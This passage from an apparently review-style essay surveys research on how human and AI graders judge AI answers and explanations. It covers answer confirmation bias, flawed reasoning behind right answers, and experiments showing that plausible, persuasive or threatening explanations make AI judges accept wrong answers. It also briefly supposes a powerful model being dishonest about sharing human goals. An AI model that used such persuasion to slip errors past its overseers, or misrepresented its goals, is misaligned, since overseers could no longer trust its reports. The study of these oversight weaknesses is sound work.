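| Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading flawed solutions with right answers | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

Of the models, o1, released in 2024, scored lowest on the last task, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%. When the answer was right, the human participants were about 3.3 times as likely to give full marks to a sound solution as to a flawed one. That ratio was about 1.3 for o1, 2 for GPT-5 and somewhat under 6 for Fable 5. However, the human participants had easier problems, all from the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. The models also graded solutions to competition problems, on which they did worse.

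Sun and colleagues conclude that the models show answer confirmation bias: they often solve the problem themselves, see that the given answer matches theirs, and then approve the reasoning. Three kinds of evidence, of varying strength, support this conclusion.

An AI annotator examined what the models wrote while grading. It found that they often worked out the answer independently, then either missed the flaw in the reasoning or noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. The models mostly stopped inventing justifications when the answer they were grading was wrong. The annotator agreed with human labels only 74% of the time, and for some models it had only summaries of the reasoning.

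The second comes from the internal activity of open models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect from this activity whether a model was treating a solution as valid. When a flawed solution fooled GPT-oss-20B, the classifier's estimated probability that the model considered it valid rose from about 50% to above 80% as the model reasoned, so in these cases the model's judgement got worse with more reasoning.

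For the third, they replaced the internal activity at the answer with activity produced by a wrong answer, one larger than the original. This overturned between 52% and 86% of the mistaken approvals, depending on the model. The result shows that the answer influences the verdict, but a careful checker would also object to an answer that no longer followed from the steps. Yeadon and colleagues' experiment with false answers provides cleaner evidence because it kept the solution the same.

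### Whether an omitted step is an error

A charitable grader could object that many VAIR solutions are not really wrong. A solution that skips a step any competent reader can supply may seem terse but correct, and one with shuffled steps is untidy but still includes every step. The results fit this objection. Most models caught circular reasoning, but every model did poorly on missing steps and many struggled with shuffled ones. People were close to chance on missing steps.

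Even some of the circular cases are debatable. One problem says that Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and asks for the number of trucks. The damaged solution cites a meaningless "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer is 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the writer with an equation the writer had not written. But the solution also notes that 20 plus its double is 60, which is a valid check of the answer.

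Sun and colleagues can reply that their instructions, with six graded examples, told graders to mark such solutions down, so the graders' low scores are failures to apply the stated standard. A grader that silently fills a gap correctly does no harm to an overseer who only wants the right number, but it could badly mislead one who wants to know whether the model had a reason for that number. The objection is also weak in cases of missing premises, because even a charitable reader can't deduce a fact that the problem doesn't state.

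Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, avoid some of this dispute by checking each model against its own judgment. They asked ten models to write a right answer with deliberately flawed reasoning, and later asked each model to judge what it had written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with themselves averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 when the answer was wrong as well. GPT-4o recognised its own flawed reasoning every time, while the newer GPT-5 did no better than chance. A disagreement could mean either that the model misjudged its flawed reasoning or that it failed to write flawed reasoning in the first place.

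### Pupils with lucky misconceptions

People also reach right answers by wrong methods, and research on pupils shows that how often this happens depends greatly on the question. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) examined 20,964 responses to 15 multiple-choice questions on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Each pupil chose an answer and wrote a short explanation. Expert raters had judged the reasoning to be flawed in 343 of the right answers, or under 3%.

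About 4% of the flawed explanations came with a right answer, compared with 22% of the flawed physics solutions. One likely reason for the lower rate is that the question writers matched each wrong option to a known misconception, so a pupil with that misconception would find a wrong answer that fit it.

Two questions account for 71% of the 343 cases. One asks for (−8) − (−5). A pupil might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3, and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3. The other question asks for A in A/10 = 9/15. When Imran and Bulathwela excluded these two questions, those that pupils could answer by a memorised rule were no more prone to right answers from unsound reasoning than those that tested understanding. Question writers can therefore prevent many of these cases by checking whether a common mistake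 gives the right answer for the numbers chosen.

Detecting flawed reasoning behind right answers afterwards is much harder. A small model trained on Eedi responses recognised nearly all the wrong answers but only 57% of the flawed explanations behind right ones. It seems to have learned that a right answer means sound reasoning, as it nearly always does in this collection. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of the flawed explanations, but Imran and Bulathwela estimate that it would raise about four false alarms for each genuine case, because genuine cases are rare.

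Some explanations are too short to judge. In a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela let graders ask for clarification. The open model Gemma 4 26B detected 84% of the flawed explanations behind right answers and asked for clarification on another 12%. In most of the cases where it asked for clarification, the human raters had not identified a specific misconception either. But it also wrongly flagged 18% of the pupils whose answer and reasoning were both sound, or about eight false alarms per genuine case. When such flaws are rare, an objection to the reasoning behind a right answer is weak evidence of a flaw.

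### Harder problems and stricter standards

Flawed reasoning behind right answers becomes much more common on hard problems. Early evidence comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which experts identified the first error in solutions by open models of the time. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did similar work with two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

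| Problems | Source | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic | Zheng and colleagues | 3.5% |
| MATH, school competitions | Zheng and colleagues | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Zheng and colleagues | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad level | Zheng and colleagues | 51.8% |
| High-school olympiad problems from a web forum | Guo and colleagues | 42% |
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | Guo and colleagues | 46% |
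| International Mathematical Olympiad | Guo and colleagues | 13 of 13 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Yeadon and colleagues | 16% |

Simple arithmetic explains part of the trend. Let s be the share of a model's solutions that are sound, and g the chance that a flawed solution still reaches the right answer. Then:

flawed share of right answers = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

For the physics solutions, s is 55% and g is 22%, so 16% of right answers have flawed reasoning. With the same g, that figure would be only about 2% if the problems were easy enough for 90% of solutions to be sound, and 47% if just 20% were sound. Harder problems lead to fewer sound solutions, so flawed reasoning accounts for a larger share of the right answers, even if a flawed solution is no more likely to reach the right answer.

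The formula also suggests that the problem should shrink as models improve, and some evidence supports this. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, with flawed reasoning in 4 of those solutions. The weaker o4-mini answered 25 correctly, with flawed reasoning in 12 of those.

Some of these successes may have come from memory rather than luck. Mang and colleagues also made the small model answer competition problems without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model did best, at 83%, on problems where its written solution had jumped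 to the right answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had partly memorised the answers during training, which would mean that its written reasoning didn't produce them.

The rates in the table are not comparable across sources because each research group defined errors differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a missing justification if it affected the solution's validity, and Guo and colleagues counted any logical gap. Yeadon and colleagues did not count omissions, which probably helps explain why their rate is so low for such difficult questions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let their annotators ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. They still found flawed solutions with right answers in every model and benchmark they tested, and generating many solutions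 and selecting the best did not eliminate them.

The standard used to judge reasoning can affect how often right answers are found to have flawed reasoning more than the difficulty of the problems does. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses an automatic score to judge the reasoning of three small models. By that score, 55% of their right answers on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, had flawed reasoning, compared with the 3.5% that Zheng and colleagues' experts found on the same benchmark. The two studies tested different models, but that difference can hardly explain a sixteenfold gap.

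A strict standard is more natural for the hardest problems, such as olympiad problems, which ask for proofs. A contestant who guesses the answer from small cases has solved little of the problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones are far better at proofs.

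### An economics exam with separate marks

Most of these studies concern mathematics, but *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 problems in graduate microeconomics and marked the answer and the reasoning separately. Each problem had a plain version and one with an irrelevant passage added. The figures below are for responses to prompts that asked for an explanation.

| Share of responses | Plain version | With irrelevant passage |
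|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The marks for answers and reasoning are close, and the irrelevant passage lowered both by similar amounts. On the plain version, at least 4.3% of responses (about 7% of those with right answers) must have had a right answer but failed the reasoning mark. But the 6.8% of responses with no explanation also failed that mark, so missing explanations could account for the entire gap.

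The third row shows that a grader who checked only whether each answer followed from its explanation would have accepted most of the wrong answers. Even if every right answer followed from its explanation, at least 63% of the wrong answers to the plain version must have done so too, as must at least 70% of those to the version with the irrelevant passage.

The close match between the first two rows may come partly from the judge rather than from the models' reasoning. An AI judge gave all the marks, and it could see the verified answer and a worked solution. Yeadon and colleagues found that graders in that position let the answer influence how they judged the steps. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample, but two judges can share a bias.

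### When the grade copies a guess about the answer

An overseer often has some idea of the answer before reading the explanation, perhaps from a quick attempt at the problem. A good grade for the reasoning then looks like a second piece of evidence. The correct way to combine the two is:

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the guess × likelihood ratio of the grade, given the guess

Suppose that a model is right 65% of the time, as in the physics experiment, and that its answer matches the overseer's guess. If a match is four times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, the chance that the answer is right rises to 88%. If a good reasoning grade is also twice as likely for a right answer, regardless of the overseer's guess, such a grade raises the chance to 94%. But if the grader approved the reasoning only because the answer matched the same guess, the chance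 stays at 88%, because counting the grade as further evidence would count the guess twice.

Copying does the most harm when the grader's guess and the answer share a mistake, because the grader then sees no disagreement. Two models with similar training may share a misconception, and a persuasive explanation can convince a grader of a wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues simulated this situation with false answers, which led graders to retract more than half of the errors they had already found. An answer that the prompt presents as correct may sway a grader more than its own tentative guess does. Still, the graders in the VAIR study had no answer key, and they also often approved bad reasoning after working out the answer themselves.

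An overseer can reduce the copying by having the grader commit to a verdict on the steps before seeing any reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tried this and then revealed the right answer. The graders then flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions that they had first passed, but only 18% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The two verdicts therefore contain different information, and an overseer should record both.

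It also helps to make the grader name the first false step. A general verdict of "unsound" could have any basis, but a second reader can check an objection to a particular equation without knowing the final answer.

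## How human graders respond to explanations of wrong answers

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people caught about 80% of the flawed solutions that had wrong answers. But the problems were grade-school level, and most participants could solve them without help. Overseers need explanations most when they can't work out the answer themselves. The third premise of the case for grading explanations is that graders can tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only reads well in those cases. A fair test on people needs to include both right and wrong answers, and to compare judgments made with explanations against judgments made from the answers alone.

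### Accepting more answers, right and wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people use an AI system's advice to classify reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Si and colleagues (2023) found much the same when people checked facts with a language model's explanations, though they had only 16 participants in each condition.

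*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity to control whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Every participant saw responses of each kind.

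Explanations made graders rely more on both right and wrong answers. A grader who became more lenient would show the same pattern, so this isn't evidence that explanations helped graders tell the two apart. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Leniency alone can't produce that combination, so sources must have helped graders tell right answers from wrong ones.

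Participants paid some attention to what the explanations said. Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves, and people relied on wrong answers less in those cases than when the explanation was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the responses containing them may have differed in other ways too. If people depend on contradictions to spot wrong answers, they will catch fewer wrong answers as models learn to write more consistently.

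Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested whether the persuasiveness of an explanation matters in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. For each task, three groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. The model's predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

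None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. Participants followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions, which would mean that explanations also made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

However, these explanations gave readers little to check. One student in the data was 17, studied for five to ten hours a week, had never failed a class and had been absent twice. The model's explanation could include those facts as reasons to expect a pass, but participants could already see them in the table, and they are also true of some students who fail. The explanation for a wrong prediction may therefore contain no faulty step. This makes the experiment better evidence of how people respond to true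 but inconclusive reasons than of whether they can detect unsound ones.

### Reasons for rejecting an idea

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied the screening of 48 entries to a real global health competition run by MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The study recruited 72 experts and 156 other screeners to decide which entries should advance to the next round. They made some decisions without AI, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with both a recommendation and a written rationale.

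Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI advice, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the model recommended passing an entry, or failing it on an objective criterion. But when the model recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the advice 12 points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale may have mattered less for objective criteria because screeners can look up the relevant facts in the application. For subjective criteria, they have little to check the rationale against except their own impression.

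Experts and other screeners responded similarly. But the researchers counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, so the finding may not extend to people with deep knowledge of the medical problem an entry addresses.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study, which compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. The model's recommendations improved the screeners' decisions only when they came without a rationale, even though screeners followed recommendations with a rationale more often. Rationales made screeners less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. In particular, screeners followed more of its mistaken advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced.

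The panel's verdict is a judgement, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded. But if the rationales had helped screeners recognise bad advice, screeners who saw them should have agreed with the panel more than screeners who saw only the recommendations.

### Opposite results on law-school questions

Explanations do sometimes help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, with ChatGPT-5's answers. The researchers chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw only the model's answers. The others also saw either the probability the model assigned to each option, an explanation by a human expert, or an explanation by the model.

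| What students saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they had not just become more lenient. They were also the only group to exceed the model's accuracy of 60%. But they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

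Fernandes and colleagues also used ten LSAT questions in their experiment with 559 people, but found that people who saw GPT-5's answers with summaries of its reasoning were no more accurate than people who saw only its answers. GPT-5 was right on five of the questions.

It is unclear from that null result whether people accepted more answers. Half the answers were right and half were wrong, so overall accuracy could have stayed the same because people accepted more of both or because they ignored the summaries. But if the summaries had helped as much as the explanations in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected the effect.

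Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. The students in Cohen and colleagues' experiment read an explanation of the answer, while the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment read a summary of how the model had worked through the problem. Cohen and colleagues also recruited students with backgrounds in science and technology and paid them for each right answer.

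The choice of questions may matter just as much. Cohen and colleagues used only four wrong answers, so if two of them had obviously flawed explanations, they could account for much of the benefit. Fernandes and colleagues had about 190 people in each group instead of 20. The larger groups make the average for their ten questions more precise but provide little more evidence about how people would do on other LSAT questions.

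Fernandes and colleagues also tested a third group, who read the model's full reasoning before they could press a button to see its answer. This group did worse than the group that saw only answers. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b for this group because GPT-5 does not reveal its full reasoning. They picked questions on which the two models performed equally well, but they could not separate the effect of the reasoning's length from the effects of its style and of hiding the answer.

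### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People who work with a model can do better than the model alone without evaluating any of its arguments. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that this probably happened in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model or unassisted people. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

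Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and deferred to the model if they didn't.

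An invented example shows how well this strategy can work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 four-option questions, and a model is right on 70% of those 400 and 70% of the other 600. If the person answers the 400 and accepts the model's answers to the other 600, they get 820 right, or 82%. The model alone would score 70%, and the person alone would score about 55% by guessing on the other 600.

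On the 600 questions where this grader needs the model's help, they accept every answer, right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. They look capable overall because they accept all of the model's right answers and only 60% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.7.

The strategy becomes useless for oversight as the model improves. If the model learns everything the person knows and gets 90% of the other questions right, the pair scores 94%, the same as the model alone, because the person catches none of its 60 mistakes.

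Conversation length is only indirect evidence that people used this strategy, since harder questions would probably lead to longer conversations anyway. But Bowman and colleagues also asked questions about stories that were too long to read in the five minutes allowed, so participants could seldom have known the answers already. On those questions, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy, which fits the explanation.

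Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that people were unlikely to be able to answer alone. They asked 192 people four two-option questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Half the participants also saw the model's arguments for both options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also saw arguments for both options | 73% |

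People who only chatted with the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also saw arguments for both options did not differ significantly from the model. Both groups would have done at least as well on average by accepting the model's answers.

The graders may still have had some ability to spot mistakes. When most answers are right, a grader with some skill can score lower than one who accepts every answer.

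### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people far more opportunity to check. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and asked each one 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and a long argument for it, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for how to investigate its answer. Everyone then revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final estimate.

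GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% of the time with them, which is not a significant difference. They were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. They showed some discernment, since by the end people without the suggestions had increased their odds on the model's answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong. But checking should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers, so even the smaller increase was a failure.

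The suggestions made participants slightly worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Participants who received them became less confident in the right answers than the other group did, but no less confident in the wrong ones. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model got wrong, and judged that only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every question had at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no reliable way to recognise it.

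Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They distinguish this from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Participants' accounts show signs of both. One participant became more confident in a wrong answer after finding "no information which specifically disputed" it. Another, who had struggled to understand a legal question, leaned towards the model's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

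Finding no contradiction can justify more confidence in an answer. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for half of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, while finding one divides them by 10. If people weighed both outcomes correctly, their log odds that a wrong answer is right would fall on average, because the large decreases would outweigh the small increases.

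In the experiment, the average rose. Participants evidently gave too much weight to supporting information, or overestimated their chances of finding a contradiction if one existed. Non-experts find legal and surgical sources hard to search and interpret, so they could plausibly have overestimated their chances even without a bias towards the model's answer.

Everyone in this experiment saw the model's answer before doing their research. A stronger test of confirmation bias would have some people do their research first. Everyone also saw the supporting argument, so it's unclear how much of their confidence came from the argument and how much from knowing that the model was usually right.

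### Fluent text and costly checks

People may also trust an explanation because it is easy or pleasant to read. The best evidence that they respond to features unrelated to correctness comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), in which people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

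Steyvers and colleagues also found that the model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, a difference the researchers call the discrimination gap. The gap narrowed when they reworded explanations to reflect that confidence. Hedging helped much less in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, where it did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

Fernandes and colleagues found that participants in all three groups overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and that those who read the full reasoning overestimated the most. Overestimation correlated with how much people enjoyed using the AI rather than how much they trusted it. The researchers infer that people mistook ease of reading for understanding. But the causation could run the other way, since people who thought they were doing well may simply have enjoyed themselves more.

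Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't always make people rely on it more. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, reliance was highest with neutral explanations and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Participants also took much longer to respond to the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the language made them suspicious.

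People may also accept a wrong answer because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people relied on wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort, and that explanations in earlier studies may have failed to help because they did not make checking easier.

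Cohen and colleagues' experiments with visual puzzles fit this account. Twenty-seven people chose the shape that completed each pattern, first on their own, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
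| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. When the AI was wrong and its answer differed from a participant's first choice, the explanation did not help the participant recover.

In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who read written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers to such puzzles, compared with 37.5% of those who saw probabilities instead. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers called these results a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper but dropped the phrase when they revised it. Dropping it was justified, because the differences in how often the groups corrected wrong answers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

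A reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT question with the passage it discusses. Checking a verbal explanation of a visual pattern takes more work, because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. That could be why written explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not with the visual patterns. But the two tasks also used different models and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

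The effort of checking could also explain why sources helped people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while 20 minutes of online research did not help Recchia and colleagues' participants. A link can take a reader straight to the relevant fact, but someone researching the law of evidence has to find the right rule and then work out whether it applies.

### When accepting every answer is rational

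Accepting the answers of a model that is usually right can be reasonable, even when an explanation looks suspicious. If a model is right 95% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right start at 19 to 1. If a reader then notices something suspicious in the explanation, and such suspicions are three times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, the odds fall to about 6.3 to 1, or an 86% chance that the answer is right. A reader whose only alternative is their own answer should usually accept the model's. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment lost accuracy by not doing so.

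An overseer should still want to know about the suspicion, because it raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to about 14%. That may be reason enough to consult an expert, especially if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. A grader can reasonably accept the answer, but if they don't record the suspicion, the overseer won't know about the higher risk.

Deference also hides drops in a model's reliability. If the model's accuracy fell from 95% to 60% on a new kind of question, a grader who always deferred would still approve every answer, so anyone monitoring the approval rate would see no change.

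The case for deferring to a model also depends on its past record being a good guide to the answer in question. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a person judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share human goals. The model may have answered thousands of scientific questions correctly, but that is weak evidence that it is being honest about its goals. A grader who defers because of that record is assuming much of what they were supposed to investigate.

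Even an overseer who wants careful checking may struggle to pay for it. If one answer in 50 is wrong and each takes 20 minutes to check, a perfect grader will spend nearly 17 hours for every mistake they find. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research which found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The researchers conclude that an organisation may rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting a better system, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps its staff attentive.

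## How AI graders respond to explanations of wrong answers

An AI grader can check thousands of answers for less than it costs to keep one person checking carefully. But like people, it may accept a wrong answer because the explanation is convincing. Researchers can test this more cleanly on AI graders than on people, because a model can grade the same answer several times with different explanations and have no memory of the earlier versions.

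### One answer, five explanations

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran this test with questions about images. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen AI graders, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, then saw each image, question and answer, without an answer key, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation:

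- A chain of thought, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with its answer.
- A plain justification, which it wrote afterwards. One, for a chart of national incomes, points out that the lowest line is Pakistan's and the next is Ethiopia's.
- A persuasive argument, which rewrites the chain of thought using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats.
- A vacuous explanation, which mentions "several key visual elements" but names none.
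- A mismatched explanation, which is the chain of thought for a different question in the same subject.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
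| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

The graders did poorly even without explanations. They accepted 58% of wrong answers and 77% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. With any of the three plausible explanations, they accepted about 13 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 11 points more of the right ones. Their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, and their accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

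The results don't rule out a real change in discriminability (d'). For plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.26, and the graders started with a d' of only about 0.5.

Graders also accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called definitely incorrect when they saw the same answers with a plausible explanation. They accepted only 10% with a vacuous explanation, so they were evidently responding to how well the text supported the answer, not just to the presence of text. When the explanation was about something else, they rejected more than half of the right answers, although they had been told to judge only whether the answer was correct based on the image.

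Persuasive rhetoric added nothing on average. Threats made graders reject wrong answers 15 points less often, and a dense list of information had a 14-point effect. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the explanations were didn't correlate with how much they misled the graders. But every persuasive argument had to use the same evidence as the original chain of thought, so the graders saw much the same case in different words. The experiment doesn't show how much invented evidence would mislead them.

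### Two graders that behaved differently

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers that had no explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% of those with plausible explanations. Vacuous explanations made it slightly stricter by the same amount, so the support an explanation gave the answer seems to have had little effect. Cai and colleagues ran every commercial grader at its lowest reasoning setting, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest setting allows more reasoning than the others', which may have helped it.

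GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones when given plausible explanations, and its d' rose by 0.22 to 0.50. However, its d' also rose by 0.29 with vacuous explanations, so much of the gain can't have come from the explanations' content. On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when given plain justifications (70.8%, down from 75.0%).

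### Warning the grader

Cai and colleagues added one of five instructions to the prompts of ten graders reading persuasive arguments. Telling graders to be conservative about accepting answers worked best. They rejected 30.4% of wrong answers, up from 24.4%, but still well below the 40.2% they rejected when they saw no explanations. Telling them to work out their own answer first raised the rate to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them, or asking them to summarise it, changed the average rate by less than a percentage point.

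Both of the more successful instructions also led graders to reject more right answers. A rough calculation from the average rates gives a d' of about 0.5 without explanations, with them, and with each of the five instructions. For example, the instruction to be conservative raised the open model Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers from 26% to 49% and of right answers from 10% to 25%, while its d' stayed at 0.64.

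An overseer who finds such a grader too lenient could therefore make it stricter with an instruction or withhold the explanation, but neither would make it much better at recognising mistakes.

### Harder questions and other writers

The researchers removed questions that GPT-5.4 could not answer even with extended thinking, and questions that were unclear or mislabelled. A strong model can therefore solve the questions in the main set with effort, but the graders, working quickly, answered only 52% of them correctly on average. Graders would probably accept far fewer wrong answers to ordinary questions. The experiment also can't show what happens on questions that no model can answer, where overseers most need help.

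The graders correctly answered 93% of a separate set of 70 easy questions themselves. When GPT-5.4 mini deliberately gave wrong answers to these questions, the graders rejected 84% of the answers without explanations and 77% of those with persuasive arguments. The effect of persuasive arguments was about half as large, but it persisted when graders usually knew the answer.

Further tests suggest that the result isn't specific to the style of GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote all the main explanations. Graders' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini's plain justifications and by 12.4 points with Gemini 3 Flash's. On the questions about everyday scenes, it fell by 15.5 points with explanations by Grok 4.6.

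The choice of grader mattered more. In that last test, three of the strongest commercial graders lost at most 4.2 points, while the open models lost an average of 20.3. Eight of the 14 graders in the main experiment were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so that experiment's averages probably overstate the effect on the best systems.

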